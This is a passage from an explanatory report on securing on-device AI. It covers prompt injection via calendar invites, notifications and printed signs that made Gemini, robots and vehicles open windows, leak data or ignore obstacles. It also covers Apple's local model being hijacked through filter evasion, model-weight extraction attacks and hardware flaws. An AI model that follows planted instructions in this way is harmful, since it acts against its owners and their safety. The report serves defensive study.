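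### Why a model mixes up data and instructions

Suppose the owner asks the phone's assistant to summarise new messages. The assistant's software joins several pieces of text together: the developer's instructions, a list of tools (actions the model can request, such as opening a web page), the owner's request and the messages. It splits the result into tokens, and the model calculates

p(t_(n+1) | t₁, t₂, …, t_n)

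which is the probability of each possible next token, given all the earlier ones. The software adds a likely token to the end and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. A developer's rule against opening links and a stranger's request to open one are both just tokens in the same sequence.

Developers can put markers around the messages and train the model to give the marked text less weight. This makes the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but does not guarantee that it will ignore them.

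Programmers can reliably prevent a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command, as Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains. Language models have no such separation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, according to ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the agency recommends viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

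*Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) tested models trained for a single task instead of for following instructions in general. Attacks succeeded much less often on these models, but some still worked, and the models that wrote better summaries tended to be easier to hijack.

### From a message to an open window

The owner may not be able to see the attacker's text. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes giving two assistants, Claude and Codex, a PDF of an algebra quiz with an extra problem that did not appear on the page. Both solved the hidden problem. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found hidden instructions for AI assistants in real phishing emails.

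An attacker can falsify the summary if the assistant can only write summaries, but can do more damage if it has tools. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and sent the invitations to their own accounts. When an account's owner asked Google's Gemini assistant about upcoming events, the assistant read the titles.

Gemini used a central model that called separate agents for the calendar, the home and the phone. The calendar agent could not start the home agent, but it passed the event title to the central model. The title contained an instruction to wait until the owner said something like "thanks" and then open a window in the home. Waiting for the owner's next remark got around the rule against one agent starting another. The researchers also turned on a boiler, started a Zoom video call and sent the titles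 of the owner's meetings to an outside server. They describe 14 attacks and demonstrated most of them, but give no success rates.

Google then blocked such delayed instructions. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) reports that Yair tried again with ordinary message notifications, and the old method failed every time. He inferred from trial and error that Google's new check compared the owner's reply with the assistant's last question, so "yes" could open a window only if the assistant had just asked about it. His message therefore made the assistant ask about the window in a form the owner would not notice, such as in a foreign language, and then ask something harmless in English. The owner's "yes" counted as an answer to both questions.

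The same method stored a false memory and set up a daily task that read the owner's recent messages. It also started a Zoom call, but for that demonstration SafeBreach had set up the test phone so that a trusted web address led to SafeBreach's own server. A real attacker would need a website that Google's checks rated as safe.

In both studies, the language model ran on Google's servers, so these were not attacks on a local model. The phone received the message, spoke the answer and opened the apps, while connected equipment moved the window. The attacks are still good evidence of what an assistant with tools can do to a home.

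### Signs that robots read

Some robots decide what to do using a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together. Anyone who can put a sign in front of such a robot can give it text to read. Unlike the stickers described earlier, these signs use ordinary words.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested how printed signs affected the commands that models gave a small robotic vehicle when another vehicle blocked its way. The correct command was to stop. OpenAI's GPT-4o told the vehicle to proceed in 88% of cases with a sign on the obstacle and 93% with a sign beside the route, compared with 4% without a sign. InternVL, a smaller open model, did so in 54% and 42% of cases, compared with 17% without a sign. In one answer, GPT-4o mentioned a possible collision but still took the words "proceed onward" to mean it was safe to go.

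GPT-4o ran in the cloud, and InternVL ran on a separate computer with a workstation graphics card. The vehicle supplied the camera and the wheels.

To find effective signs, Burbano and colleagues had one language model suggest phrases, tested them on the target, and then searched for the best colours. In a simulated drone landing with GPT-4o, a poorly chosen phrase in the best colours worked 6% of the time, good phrases in plain colours worked 26% of the time, and good phrases in good colours worked 73% of the time.

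In *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) placed 20 different notes in photographs of a robot's workspace and told three cloud models to put fruit in a blue basket. The study tested only the models' plans and never moved the robot arm. The notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

Success rates varied widely between notes. Plain labels such as "Default fruit basket" never worked. Notes that claimed to come from the operator, the system or a safety procedure worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini. A more explicit command from the operator didn't help. When the command spelled out the whole sorting rule, Gemini's failure rate rose from 21% to 41%, partly because notes could then replace the rule. In almost every successful attack, the model's explanation mentioned the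 note, so the model was following the note, not misreading the picture.

Models newer than GPT-4o (2024) have the same weakness. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) planted misleading text in Android apps that models were operating for a user. The attacks succeeded in 66.9% of scored cases with Gemini 3 Pro and 57.9% with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash.

### The attack on Apple's local model

Apple's operating systems include a small language model that apps can use through a standard interface. *Rotten Apples*, by researchers at RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, describes an attack on this model. As far as the researchers could tell, one filter checks every request before it reaches the model, and another checks every answer. If either detects unsafe text, the request fails.

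The attack combined two techniques. The first, called Neural Exec, makes the model abandon its task. An automated search finds a string of apparent gibberish that, when placed around an instruction, makes the model very likely to follow it. The same string works with any instruction, even inside a longer text that the attacker did not write.

The second technique defeats the filters by exploiting the difference between stored and displayed text. Unicode, the standard for digital text, has control characters for languages written from right to left. The researchers used these characters to store forbidden words in a form that the filters did not recognise but the screen displayed normally.

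For each test, the researchers randomly combined a task (such as correcting spelling), an offensive sentence for the model to produce, and a paragraph from Wikipedia. The attack succeeded in 76 of 100 tests. If the tests were independent, the true success rate for prompts of this kind was probably between 67% and 83%.

RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* shows that outside text could override an app's task and get offensive output past both filters. The researchers did not attack a named app or steal any data. The paper suggests that an attacker might have reached the health data in a fitness app, but that would depend on what the app let the model read and do.

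They also estimate that from 100,000 to more than a million people used vulnerable apps. This estimate comes from counting app reviews and assuming that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one, which means 20 to 200 customers per review. They saw no sign of real attacks.

RSAC told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025, and Apple released protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026. The researchers do not report repeating the 100 tests on the new versions, so it is unclear how well the protections resist variations of the attack.

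### What is different on a device

As with copied models, an attacker who owns the same phone as the target can test messages without limit and send only the one that works. If each new disguise has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, 500 independent attempts give about a 99% chance of at least one success.

The filters are also part of the product, so attackers can test against the exact version their victims have. Apple's fix took just over five months and protects only people who install it. According to TechRadar's *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (2026), Google stopped the notification attack in about three months by changing its servers, and users had nothing to install. Two cases are too few to compare the companies' speed, but Apple's users have to install the fix because the model runs on their devices.

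A phone's memory and battery limit the size of any filter that runs on it. heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence* notes that Apple's use of weaker local models before larger cloud models helps the attack. A small filter may well miss disguised instructions that a large one would catch, although none of these studies compares the two directly. Replacing the assistant's model with a larger one may not help, since Gemini 3 Pro followed planted text more often than the smaller Flash.

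Sharing one model between apps saves storage, but an attack developed for one app may also work on others. Apple's system shares a model this way, as does Google's Chrome browser, which lets web pages use its built-in Gemini Nano model. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) explains that the user has to click or make a similar gesture to start the first download, after which pages can use the model without another gesture. However, a single update to a shared model can protect every app that uses it.

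### Filtering the text

A filter can remove suspicious text, or the developer can add a warning that tells the model to ignore instructions in what it reads. Samarakoon and colleagues tested both defenses and a second check of the robot's plan. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
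| Warning in the instructions | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check of the plan | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Covering all text in the picture | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Covering all text works because the model never receives the note, but it also prevents the robot from reading a medicine label. Burbano and colleagues make the same objection for vehicles, which need to understand signs that road workers hold up.

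Warnings were much less effective in the Android tests. In *MobileWorldSafety*, a warning reduced attack success from 57.9% to 41.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 51.6% to 37.0% for a large Qwen model. The planted text was part of the app content that the model needed for its task, so it was harder to ignore than a stray note on a table.

Software can also delete text that the owner cannot see, which would have removed the extra problem from Howard's quiz, but this does not protect against instructions on a visible sign. Google told SafeBreach that an improved classifier, a model that detects injected instructions, had stopped the notification attacks, but the account includes no measurements of how many variations the classifier catches.

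### Limiting what the model can do

A successful injection can do little damage if the assistant has few permissions. An assistant that summarises messages does not need to open windows, and software outside the model can block any request to do so, regardless of what the message contains. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends giving AI agents access only to the data and commands they need. For industrial equipment, it also recommends safety mechanisms that work without the AI, such as a valve closed by a spring.

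An assistant's limits can also change during a conversation. Nassi and colleagues propose stopping the assistant from starting other agents or apps once it has read outside text. This would have blocked the calendar attacks, but it would also stop the assistant from reading an invitation and then booking a taxi to the address when the owner asks. They therefore suggest asking the owner to confirm such actions.

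Few experiments have tested how well such limits work. Nassi and colleagues rated 10 of their 14 attacks as high risk or worse, but none above medium with a full set of defences. They based these ratings on their own judgement, and assumed that an attacker facing the full set would need expertise in AI, a cluster of graphics processors and months of preparation. Google added only some of the proposed defences, and Yair got around those with plainly worded messages.

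### Asking the user

Confirmation fails when the owner doesn't know what they are confirming. In the notification attack, the model generated the confirmation question, so the attacker controlled its wording. It would be safer for ordinary software to present a fixed question about the pending action, such as "Open the bedroom window?" The owner should answer on a separate screen or after hearing exactly that question, so that a "yes" to something else does not count.

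Too many confirmation prompts would train owners to agree without reading. To reduce the number of prompts, Nassi and colleagues suggest running each request twice, with and without the outside text. If the owner asks for a summary and the assistant tries to open a window only in the run that includes the message, the message must have caused the action, so the software asks for confirmation. Nassi and colleagues did not test this, and on a phone the second run would take extra time and battery power.

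### Keeping untrusted text away from control

The strictest approach is to let one model read the message and another part of the system decide what to do. Gemini's separate agents partly did this, but they did not prevent the calendar attack because the calendar agent passed the attacker's words on to the model that controlled everything else.

The second check in the robot study had a similar weakness. The checking model received the operator's command and the proposed plan in a fresh session, but it also received the picture with the note. Some notes disguised as safety messages misled it too.

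A reader model could instead return only a fixed form, for example the sender, a date and one of five categories. The attacker's sentences would then never reach the part that controls the tools, but the attacker could still influence which values the reader chose. In the robot study, the models could choose only between red, green and blue baskets, and the notes still made them choose the wrong one. A fixed form can keep an attacker from using a message to make the assistant open a window, but the assistant could still put the wrong date in the calendar.

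## Protecting models with hardware, encryption and watermarks

Encrypting a stored model file does not protect it from someone who controls the device. Better protection needs hardware that keeps the decrypted weights away from the operating system, and a way to check that this hardware is running the right software. A full design has five steps, from powering on the device to producing a signed report of what the device has loaded.

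### From power-on to attestation

The process starts with secure boot. A processor first runs code from its boot ROM, memory whose contents are fixed when the chip is made. As Kaspersky's *Qualcomm vulnerability* (2026) explains, this code checks the digital signature of the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system.

The device also needs a key that software cannot read. Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, describes a typical arrangement as part of a proposed chip design. Each device has a public key, which anyone may know, and a private key inside the chip, which only a small isolated processor can use. The developer encrypts the weights with a random model key k, then encrypts k for one device:

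B = Encrypt(device's public key, k ‖ H)

Here ‖ joins two pieces of data, and H is a hash (a short code calculated from data) of the certificate that identifies the app. The isolated processor decrypts B, checks that the app requesting the model matches H, and passes k directly to the decryption circuit. If someone copies the encrypted model and B to another phone, that phone can't decrypt them because it has a different private key.

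Encryption hides a model but does not prove who made it. Since the device's public key is no secret, an attacker could encrypt a different model with a new key, then encrypt that key with the device's public key so that the device can decrypt both. The maker therefore has to sign the model as well. The signature should cover a version number, so that nobody can reinstall an old model with a known weakness.

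The device then decrypts the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the main operating system. Naskar tested three models without a TEE on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer whose processor and accelerator share memory. With administrative rights, and without exploiting any software flaw, he read every weight from that memory.

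The last step is attestation. During start-up, the device calculates a hash of each program it loads and stores the hashes in protected registers. A remote party later sends the device a random number, so that an old answer cannot be reused. The device signs the number and the hashes with a key held in hardware and returns them. The remote party checks that the key belongs to a genuine device and compares the hashes with those of approved versions. If the hashes include the model file, the remote party can check the model in the same way.

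| Step | What it establishes | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The device started software that its maker signed | An attacker's code runs before the operating system and can undermine the later steps |
| Key in hardware | Only the intended device can decrypt the model | Anyone with the key can decrypt the model elsewhere |
| Signature on the model | The maker released this model and nobody has changed it | The device accepts an altered model |
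| Trusted execution environment | The operating system cannot read or change the decrypted weights | Anyone who controls the operating system can copy them |
| Attestation | A remote party knows which software and model the device loaded | A compromised or simulated device passes as genuine |

These steps do not detect a backdoor already present when the maker signed the model, or a fault that changes the weights after loading. *Efficient Attestation Framework for Billion-scale On-device LLMs* (2025) proposes checking the language model itself. The method embeds a watermark in the values the model computes internally, and code in the TEE checks for it. The paper reports that the method resisted attempts to replace the model or forge the watermark.

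### The flaw in Qualcomm's boot code

In April 2026 the security company Kaspersky disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of seven series of Qualcomm chips. The chips are used in budget phones, car control units, industrial equipment, health monitors and bank terminals.

The flaw affects a function that service centres can use to repair phones that no longer start. They connect the phone to a computer by cable and send it a signed repair program. The boot ROM receives this program in pieces and checks them incorrectly, so an attacker can write any data to any address in the device's memory. According to Kaspersky ICS CERT's *KLCERT-25-012* (2026), this lets the attacker bypass secure boot and run any code with the highest privileges.

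Kaspersky told Qualcomm about the flaw in March 2025. Qualcomm promised that future chips would not have it, but nobody can repair existing ones because their boot ROM cannot be changed. An ordinary software update can fix only related weaknesses in later boot stages.

The attacker has to connect a cable to the device. Kaspersky (2026) says a few minutes are enough and warns that someone could also tamper with devices in the supply chain, although the advisory rates the attack's complexity as high. The researchers could not confirm that malicious code can survive in permanent storage. Cutting the power completely will probably remove it, but a normal restart may not, because the code can imitate one.

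That limit protects the victim of a dishonest repair shop better than it protects the maker of a model, because an owner who wants to steal a model from their own device needs the attack to work only once. Code that runs before the operating system could probably copy any model that the main processor decrypts, though Kaspersky did not demonstrate this. Such code could also record false hashes for attestation. A key in a separate security chip might stay secret, but the attacker could still ask the chip to decrypt data.

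### Why large models don't fit

The 325 KB person detector described earlier would fit easily in most TEEs. A language model with seven billion weights needs 7 GB even at one byte per weight, but protected memory on small devices is often limited to about 128 MB. Some systems can reserve more, but Naskar points out that reserving 2 GB on an 8 GB phone leaves only 6 GB for everything else. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *TZ-LLM* that keeping the weights in a phone's protected memory wastes space, but not keeping them there slows the model down.

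Speed is the other problem, because a TEE usually runs on the main processor and cannot use the accelerator. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reports that running language models entirely inside a TEE took, on average, 112 times as long as normal.

Many designs therefore split the model between the TEE and an unprotected accelerator. The accelerator multiplies inputs by disguised weights, work that accounts for about two thirds of a language model's computation, according to *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025). The TEE removes the effect of the disguise from the results and handles steps such as activation functions, which take less than 8% of the computation.

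The TEE must be able to remove the disguise with little computation. For a layer 768 numbers wide, multiplying one input by the weights takes 768², or about 590,000, multiplications. If removing the disguise took nearly as many, the TEE could just as well run the layer itself.

### Recovering disguised weights

Two ways to disguise a layer's weight matrix with little computation are to shuffle its columns and to multiply each column by a secret number. Each column is a list of numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow. Shuffling changes the order of the arrows, and multiplying by a positive number changes their length, but neither changes their direction.

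Wang and colleagues' attack, ArrowMatch, uses those directions. Most makers adapt a public model, and this adaptation (fine-tuning) barely turns the arrows. The attacker can therefore compare each disguised column a with each column b of the public parent model, using the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine between two columns, treated as arrows, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the public model has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3), and fine-tuning changes them to (3.1, 4.0) and (4.0, −2.9). The maker halves the first, doubles the second and swaps them, so the attacker sees (8.0, −5.8) and (1.55, 2.0). The cosine between (8.0, −5.8) and (4, −3) is 0.9999, but with (3, 4) it is only 0.02. The attacker now knows the original order and can estimate each secret multiplier by comparing the lengths of the matching columns.

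The gap was just as clear in real models. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle, a private column was 0.0006 from the public column it came from and 0.80 from the next closest column. ArrowMatch then corrects the remaining errors by training the copy on a small number of the victim model's answers. It defeated all five schemes that the researchers tested. On average, the copies scored 1.67 times as high as copies made without access to the weights, compared with 1.70 times when the weights were not disguised.

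*No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) had already described a similar attack on ShadowNet, one of these schemes. It removes the added noise and then matches the weights with a public model. Both attacks require the protected model to be derived from a public one, so a model trained from scratch would resist this kind of matching.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a replacement, ArrowCloak, which turns the arrows by adding a secret vector v to every column:

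disguised column = p·w + q·v

The original column is w, and the secret numbers p and q differ from column to column. ArrowMatch did little better against ArrowCloak than an attack without the weights. However, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed how to undo the defense. Because ArrowCloak pushes every column along the same line, the columns vary most in that direction, and a standard matrix calculation finds it. The attacker removes the part of each column that lies along the line, does the same to the public model, and matches the columns as before.

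This attack correctly matched at least 99.92% of the columns in six models without querying the victim model. The three recovered text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals in 94% to 99.5% of cases. For one text classifier, the whole attack took under 12 seconds.

ArrowCloak's designers gave a mathematical argument linking it to Learning with Errors, a hard problem on which much modern encryption relies. Liu and colleagues point out that the argument runs in the wrong direction. A proof would have to show that any method of breaking ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors, but the designers only rewrote their own equations to resemble that problem.

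Adding more secret vectors improves protection, but it also increases the TEE's work until splitting the model saves no arithmetic. With 256 vectors, the recovered classifier agreed with the original 74% of the time, and the TEE did about half as much arithmetic as it would to run the protected layers itself. With 512 vectors, agreement fell to 48%, no better than guessing between two answers, but the TEE did as much arithmetic as it would without splitting. LoRO takes only 1.49 times as long as unprotected inference, but it also builds its masks from a small set of vectors, so a maker should want it tested against this kind of attack. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues describe the same trade-off in general terms, saying that the schemes are either slow or insecure.

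Disguising the file or the app's code is weaker still. Unusual file formats, for example, did little to stop Ren and colleagues' tool.

### Extending protection to the accelerator

Makers would not need to disguise the weights if the accelerator could work inside the TEE. *SoK: Analysis of Accelerator TEE Designs* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 designs that allow this, 41 of them from 2022 or later. Most are research prototypes, and few would be easy to use in another product. According to the slides for the review, 43 work with only a limited range of accelerators, and 37 do not allow for differences between processors' TEEs. Makers would have to change the accelerator's software for 33 designs and its hardware for 34.

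Physical attacks are a particular problem for embedded devices because the processor and the accelerator usually share memory chips that the owner can reach. The review found that 30 of the 51 designs lack some of the memory encryption needed to protect against an attacker with physical access. One of them is *ASGARD* (2025), which brings a built-in accelerator into the TEE on existing Arm chips and reports almost no loss of speed. It protects the model from a malicious operating system but not from an owner who taps the memory.

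Attestation is often missing too. The 51 designs used 44 different accelerators, and the review found no attestation support for 34 of them. Only Huawei, Graphcore and Nvidia had complete systems, each for specific products. The 44 include graphics cards more than ten years old, so the count reflects the hardware used in research more than current products. Even where attestation exists, it may cover individual commands but not their order. An attacker who controls the operating system could then rearrange a model's operations without changing any of them.

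Nvidia's H100 accelerator ships with this kind of protection, but it is a data-centre product. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) notes that the newer hardware is still not widely available.

### Encrypting the memory

Memory encryption protects weights on their way between the memory chips and the accelerator. The usual method combines each block of data with a pad, a string of bits that looks random:

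encrypted block = block ⊕ AES(key, address ‖ version)

AES is the standard cipher, and ⊕ (XOR) flips each bit of the block where the pad has a 1. Applying the same pad again restores the block. The version number increases each time the chip writes to that address, so the chip never encrypts two writes with the same pad.

The main idea behind Naskar's design, Tessera, is that the chip can calculate the pad while waiting for the memory, because the pad does not depend on the data. On the Jetson AGX Xavier, calculating a pad took 16.8 nanoseconds and reading from memory took 43.2. Doing one after the other would take 60 nanoseconds and reduce the data rate to 72% of the maximum. Doing both at once leaves only the final XOR, and Naskar calculates a loss of about 1.6%. Nobody has built the chip, and the timings come from ordinary processors running encryption software. The design also ties each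 pad to a memory address, so a developer who encrypts the weights in advance would have to know where the device will load them.

Tessera keeps the weights secret but cannot detect changes to them. Suppose a weight is stored as 64, or 01000000, and the pad is 10110011. The memory then holds 11110011. An attacker who doesn't know the pad can still flip the first bit, leaving 01110011, which decrypts to 11000000, or −64. Naskar calls this gap the most important one to close before anyone uses the design in a product.

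To detect such changes, a chip can store an authentication code with each block, which can be calculated only with a secret key. An 8-byte code for every 64 bytes adds 12.5% to the memory traffic. With these codes alone, an attacker could still put back an old block together with its old code. Chips usually prevent this with a tree of further codes and keep the top of the tree on the chip (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design*).

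*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces this traffic by combining all the codes for a layer into one with XOR. XOR alone would let an attacker swap two blocks without changing the combined code, because it gives the same result in any order. SeDA therefore includes each block's position when calculating its code. In a simulation of a Samsung phone accelerator, SeDA slowed inference by less than 1%, compared with 21% for protection in the style of Intel's SGX.

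The reported costs rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Design | Reported cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ArrowCloak (since broken) | 2.83 times as fast as running the whole model in a TEE | Measured on a computer with Intel SGX |
| ASGARD | Almost none | Prototype for existing Arm chips |
| SGX-style memory protection | 21% slower | Simulated phone accelerator |
| SeDA | Less than 1% slower | Simulated phone accelerator |
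| Tessera | 1.6% less memory bandwidth | Calculated from timings on other chips |

Results were less favourable in the review's own simulation of complete systems. Processors encrypt memory in 64-byte blocks, but accelerators work more efficiently with blocks of thousands of bytes. Converting between the two block sizes added 40% to 45% to the time language models took to generate text.

### Watermarks

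A watermark helps a maker prove ownership of a copied model. In one common type, the maker trains the model to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs. To test a suspected copy, the maker runs these inputs through it and counts how many of the unusual answers it gives. Suppose there are 20 secret pictures and an unrelated model has a one in ten chance of giving the unusual answer to each. If the answers are independent, 15 or more matches would happen by chance only about once in 100 billion tests.

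Adding a watermark usually requires training, which the finished models in apps do not support. THEMIS, a tool presented in 2025, rebuilds a writable copy of the finished model and calculates the changes to its weights directly, so a developer without the original training setup can still add a watermark.

A watermark doesn't stop a thief from copying or using the model. The owner also has to find the stolen copy and get access to it, which is difficult if the thief uses it privately. A thief can try to weaken the watermark by retraining the model, or add another one and claim to be the real owner, so dated evidence of the original watermark helps. If every customer receives the same file, the watermark identifies the owner but not the customer who leaked it. A watermark based on secret inputs also works like a backdoor, so a scanner may report it as one.

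### What fits on a microcontroller

On the smallest devices, a 325 KB model can stay in the chip's internal memory, so an attacker has no external memory connection to tap. But many of these chips have no TEE, and where they have start-up checks, the faults described earlier can bypass them.

Other protections need more memory or energy than the device can spare. For example, storing the person detector's weights in two masked parts would take 650 KB, more than the 640 KB on a typical board. The chip could instead split each weight just before using it, but it would first have to read the unprotected weight, and reading it can leak its value.

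Huckelberry and colleagues concluded that full encrypted connections may also be too demanding. A maker can instead sign each update once and send it over an ordinary connection. The device then only needs to check one signature per update, using a public key that is useless to a thief. Signing prevents tampering, but anyone who intercepts the update can read the model.

An authentication code takes less computation than a signature, but the device must check it with the same secret key that the maker used to create it. If all the cameras in a product line share that key, someone who extracts it from one camera can create updates that the others will accept.

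## Which weaknesses recur across products

Devices share software and hardware as well as update keys. Two cameras of the same type contain the same neural network, inference engine and chip, and cameras from competing brands often share some of these parts. A weakness in a shared part therefore appears in many products, and the companies that sell them may not know about it.

### Why the same weaknesses keep appearing

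The model is the part of a product that varies least from one device to the next. Phones and computers load programs at random places in memory, so an attack that depends on exact addresses may work on one machine and fail on the next. Weights are not normally randomized this way, so a picture that fools SafetyCore on one Android phone should fool it on every phone with the same model file.

Many app makers retrain public models, so products with different models can still share the same original. Access to that original helps an attacker design misleading inputs and reverse the obfuscation of protected weights. There are also few inference engines, so a flaw in one could affect many products. Network software gives an idea of how far such a flaw can spread. Forescout's *Project Memoria*, a study of the software that connects devices to networks, lists 104 flaws affecting more than 250,000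 products from over 500 vendors.

Chips also spread weaknesses across products. A boot flaw in Qualcomm chips affects phones, car control units and health monitors, and confused deputy attacks work on accelerators from several companies. Buyers can't tell from a device's brand which chip it contains.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that edge AI devices often operate in public or uncontrolled places, where strangers can reach them, and may be difficult to supervise continuously. Attackers can also recover models and passwords from discarded devices, so the centre recommends destroying a device's encryption keys when it is retired.

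Finally, devices often stay in use after their vendor stops supporting them. Help Net Security's *The devices winning the race to get hacked in 2026* (2026) reports Forescout's data on devices in company networks. Embedded firmware and network operating systems accounted for 72% in government, 61% in retail and 56% in healthcare. Much of this firmware was outdated or unsupported, and automatic patching was limited. The data include routers and other equipment without machine learning, so they are better evidence about the systems around embedded models than about the models themselves.

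### Evidence by product

The evidence is much better for some products than for others. In the table, "commercial" means researchers demonstrated the weakness on a product on sale. "Laboratory" means they used a research model or test system that does a similar job. "No example" means the research described here includes no test of either kind. The product may still have the weakness, and others may have tested for it.

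| Product | Copying the model | Misleading inputs | Altering the model | Measuring or disturbing the chip | Accelerator software | Ordinary flaws in the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Commercial | Commercial | Commercial | Laboratory | Commercial | Commercial |
| Security camera | No example | Laboratory | No example | No example | No example | Commercial |
| Vehicle | No example | Commercial | Laboratory | No example | No example | Commercial |
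| Medical device | No example | No example | No example | Laboratory | No example | Commercial |
| Industrial controller | No example | No example | No example | No example | No example | Commercial |

The last column has a looser standard. It includes products that contain a part with a confirmed flaw, even if nobody has used that flaw to break into such a product.

Some other entries rest on only one or two results. The medical entry is the diabetes decision tree that researchers partly recovered from a microcontroller with voltage faults. The vehicle entry for misleading inputs covers the stickers that hid a stop sign from one of four cars and the umbrella that lured three commercial drones. The phone entry for measuring the chip comes from an experiment that Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe. Attackers identified a model's layers from the time each operation took on a mobile graphics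 chip, with 97.2% accuracy even when the operations' names were disguised.

Many attacks on chips and accelerators targeted general-purpose boards, which are not counted here as examples of any of the five products. A camera or controller may contain the same chip, so counting these boards would change many "no example" entries to "laboratory".

The row for phone apps is full partly because apps are easy to study. A researcher can download thousands of them for free, while the team that tested traffic signs had to borrow or rent each car.

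### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have exploited at least one machine-learning component, the driver for Samsung's neural processing unit. The flaw gives an attacker a way into the phone, whatever models it runs. On 18 September 2023, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, according to WA SOC's *Samsung Mobile Devices Use-After-Free Vulnerability* (2023), an alert from Western Australia's security operations centre. The US government's record of the flaw, NVD's *CVE-2022-22265* (2022), confirms the listing. Samsung had fixed the flaw in January 2022, so by then only phones without that update were still at risk.

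Sun and colleagues also found 60 cases of different companies using the same licence, which is indirect evidence of model theft. None of the research described here documents a criminal misleading or altering a model inside someone else's product. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because victims may not recognise them. If a camera misses an intruder in a specially printed shirt, its owner has little reason to suspect more than an ordinary mistake.

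### Memory cards that take over a device

An attacker may be able to blind a camera without attacking its model. In *Six FatFs bugs, one very large blast radius*, the security company runZero describes flaws it disclosed in July 2026 in FatFs, a small library that devices use to read memory cards and USB drives. The library is part of widely used development kits, including those of the chip makers Espressif and STMicroelectronics, and ends up in consumer devices, drones and industrial controllers.

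Three of the six flaws have a severity score of 7.6 out of 10 and can corrupt memory. In the one runZero ranks first, a malicious card makes a size calculation overflow, much like the oversized model file described earlier. The device may then read more data than its memory has room for. Another occurs when a program reserves space for a short file name but copies in a long one, which overwrites whatever comes next in memory. The other three flaws score 4.6 and can crash a device, make it hang or reveal deleted data. Attackers may also be able to reach two of the six through firmware updates, and a crash during an update could leave the device unusable.

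Many small devices lack the memory protections of a phone, and runZero warns that physical access is therefore enough to take control of them. If a camera has a card slot, a visitor with a prepared card could take it over, then copy or replace its model or raise its confidence threshold. The complete exploit that runZero published runs in an emulator, so it is uncertain how reliably it would work on a particular camera.

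The flaws are difficult to fix. runZero contacted the library's maintainer repeatedly and involved Japan's incident response centre, but received no reply. Most makers have also changed their own copy of FatFs, so they would have to check any official fix before using it. A change to the library can't fully solve the problem with long names, because the mistake is in the makers' own code.

runZero originally announced seven flaws and withdrew one after a developer disputed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-6685* records that one as an error. SC Media's *7 vulnerabilities found in widely used FatFs library* still gives the old number. It reported no attacks at the time, although exploit code was already public.

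An assessment of FatFs begun in 2017 combined a manual audit with several days of fuzz testing and found only minor problems. In March 2026 runZero tried again with a standard AI coding assistant and simple prompts. The assistant built a new fuzzer, which easily found flaws that the earlier audit had missed.

### Ninety-nine flaws in ten network stacks

Forescout tested this approach on a larger scale and published the results on 12 November 2026, according to Geller's *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (2026). Its researchers examined ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over networks. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* describes the method, in which code scanners first searched for suspicious patterns using 32 rules based on earlier investigations. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models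 then checked whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger each flaw, with help from the researchers where needed.

The scan produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates, and testing confirmed 99 of them. Sixty-six were previously unknown, and 52% of those had a high or critical severity rating. The automated analysis took about 10 hours and validation another 80. The models cost between $1,200 and $2,300, or $12 to $23 per confirmed flaw.

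Forescout compares those 90 hours with about nine months of manual analysis in Project Memoria. The comparison favours the new system because it leaves out the time spent building that system. The company had also studied seven of the ten stacks before. The system found only 33 of the 82 known flaws in a test, so finding no flaws would be poor evidence that a product is secure. Software without available source code cost about six times as much to inspect and took twice as long.

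The affected stacks are in industrial, medical and network equipment, and Siemens has identified several of its building controllers as vulnerable. One investigation involved a discontinued wireless access point whose maker had gone out of business, leaving no vendor to issue a patch. The system found seven more flaws in that device, including administrator credentials that nobody can change.

### Why an unpatched device is safe for less time

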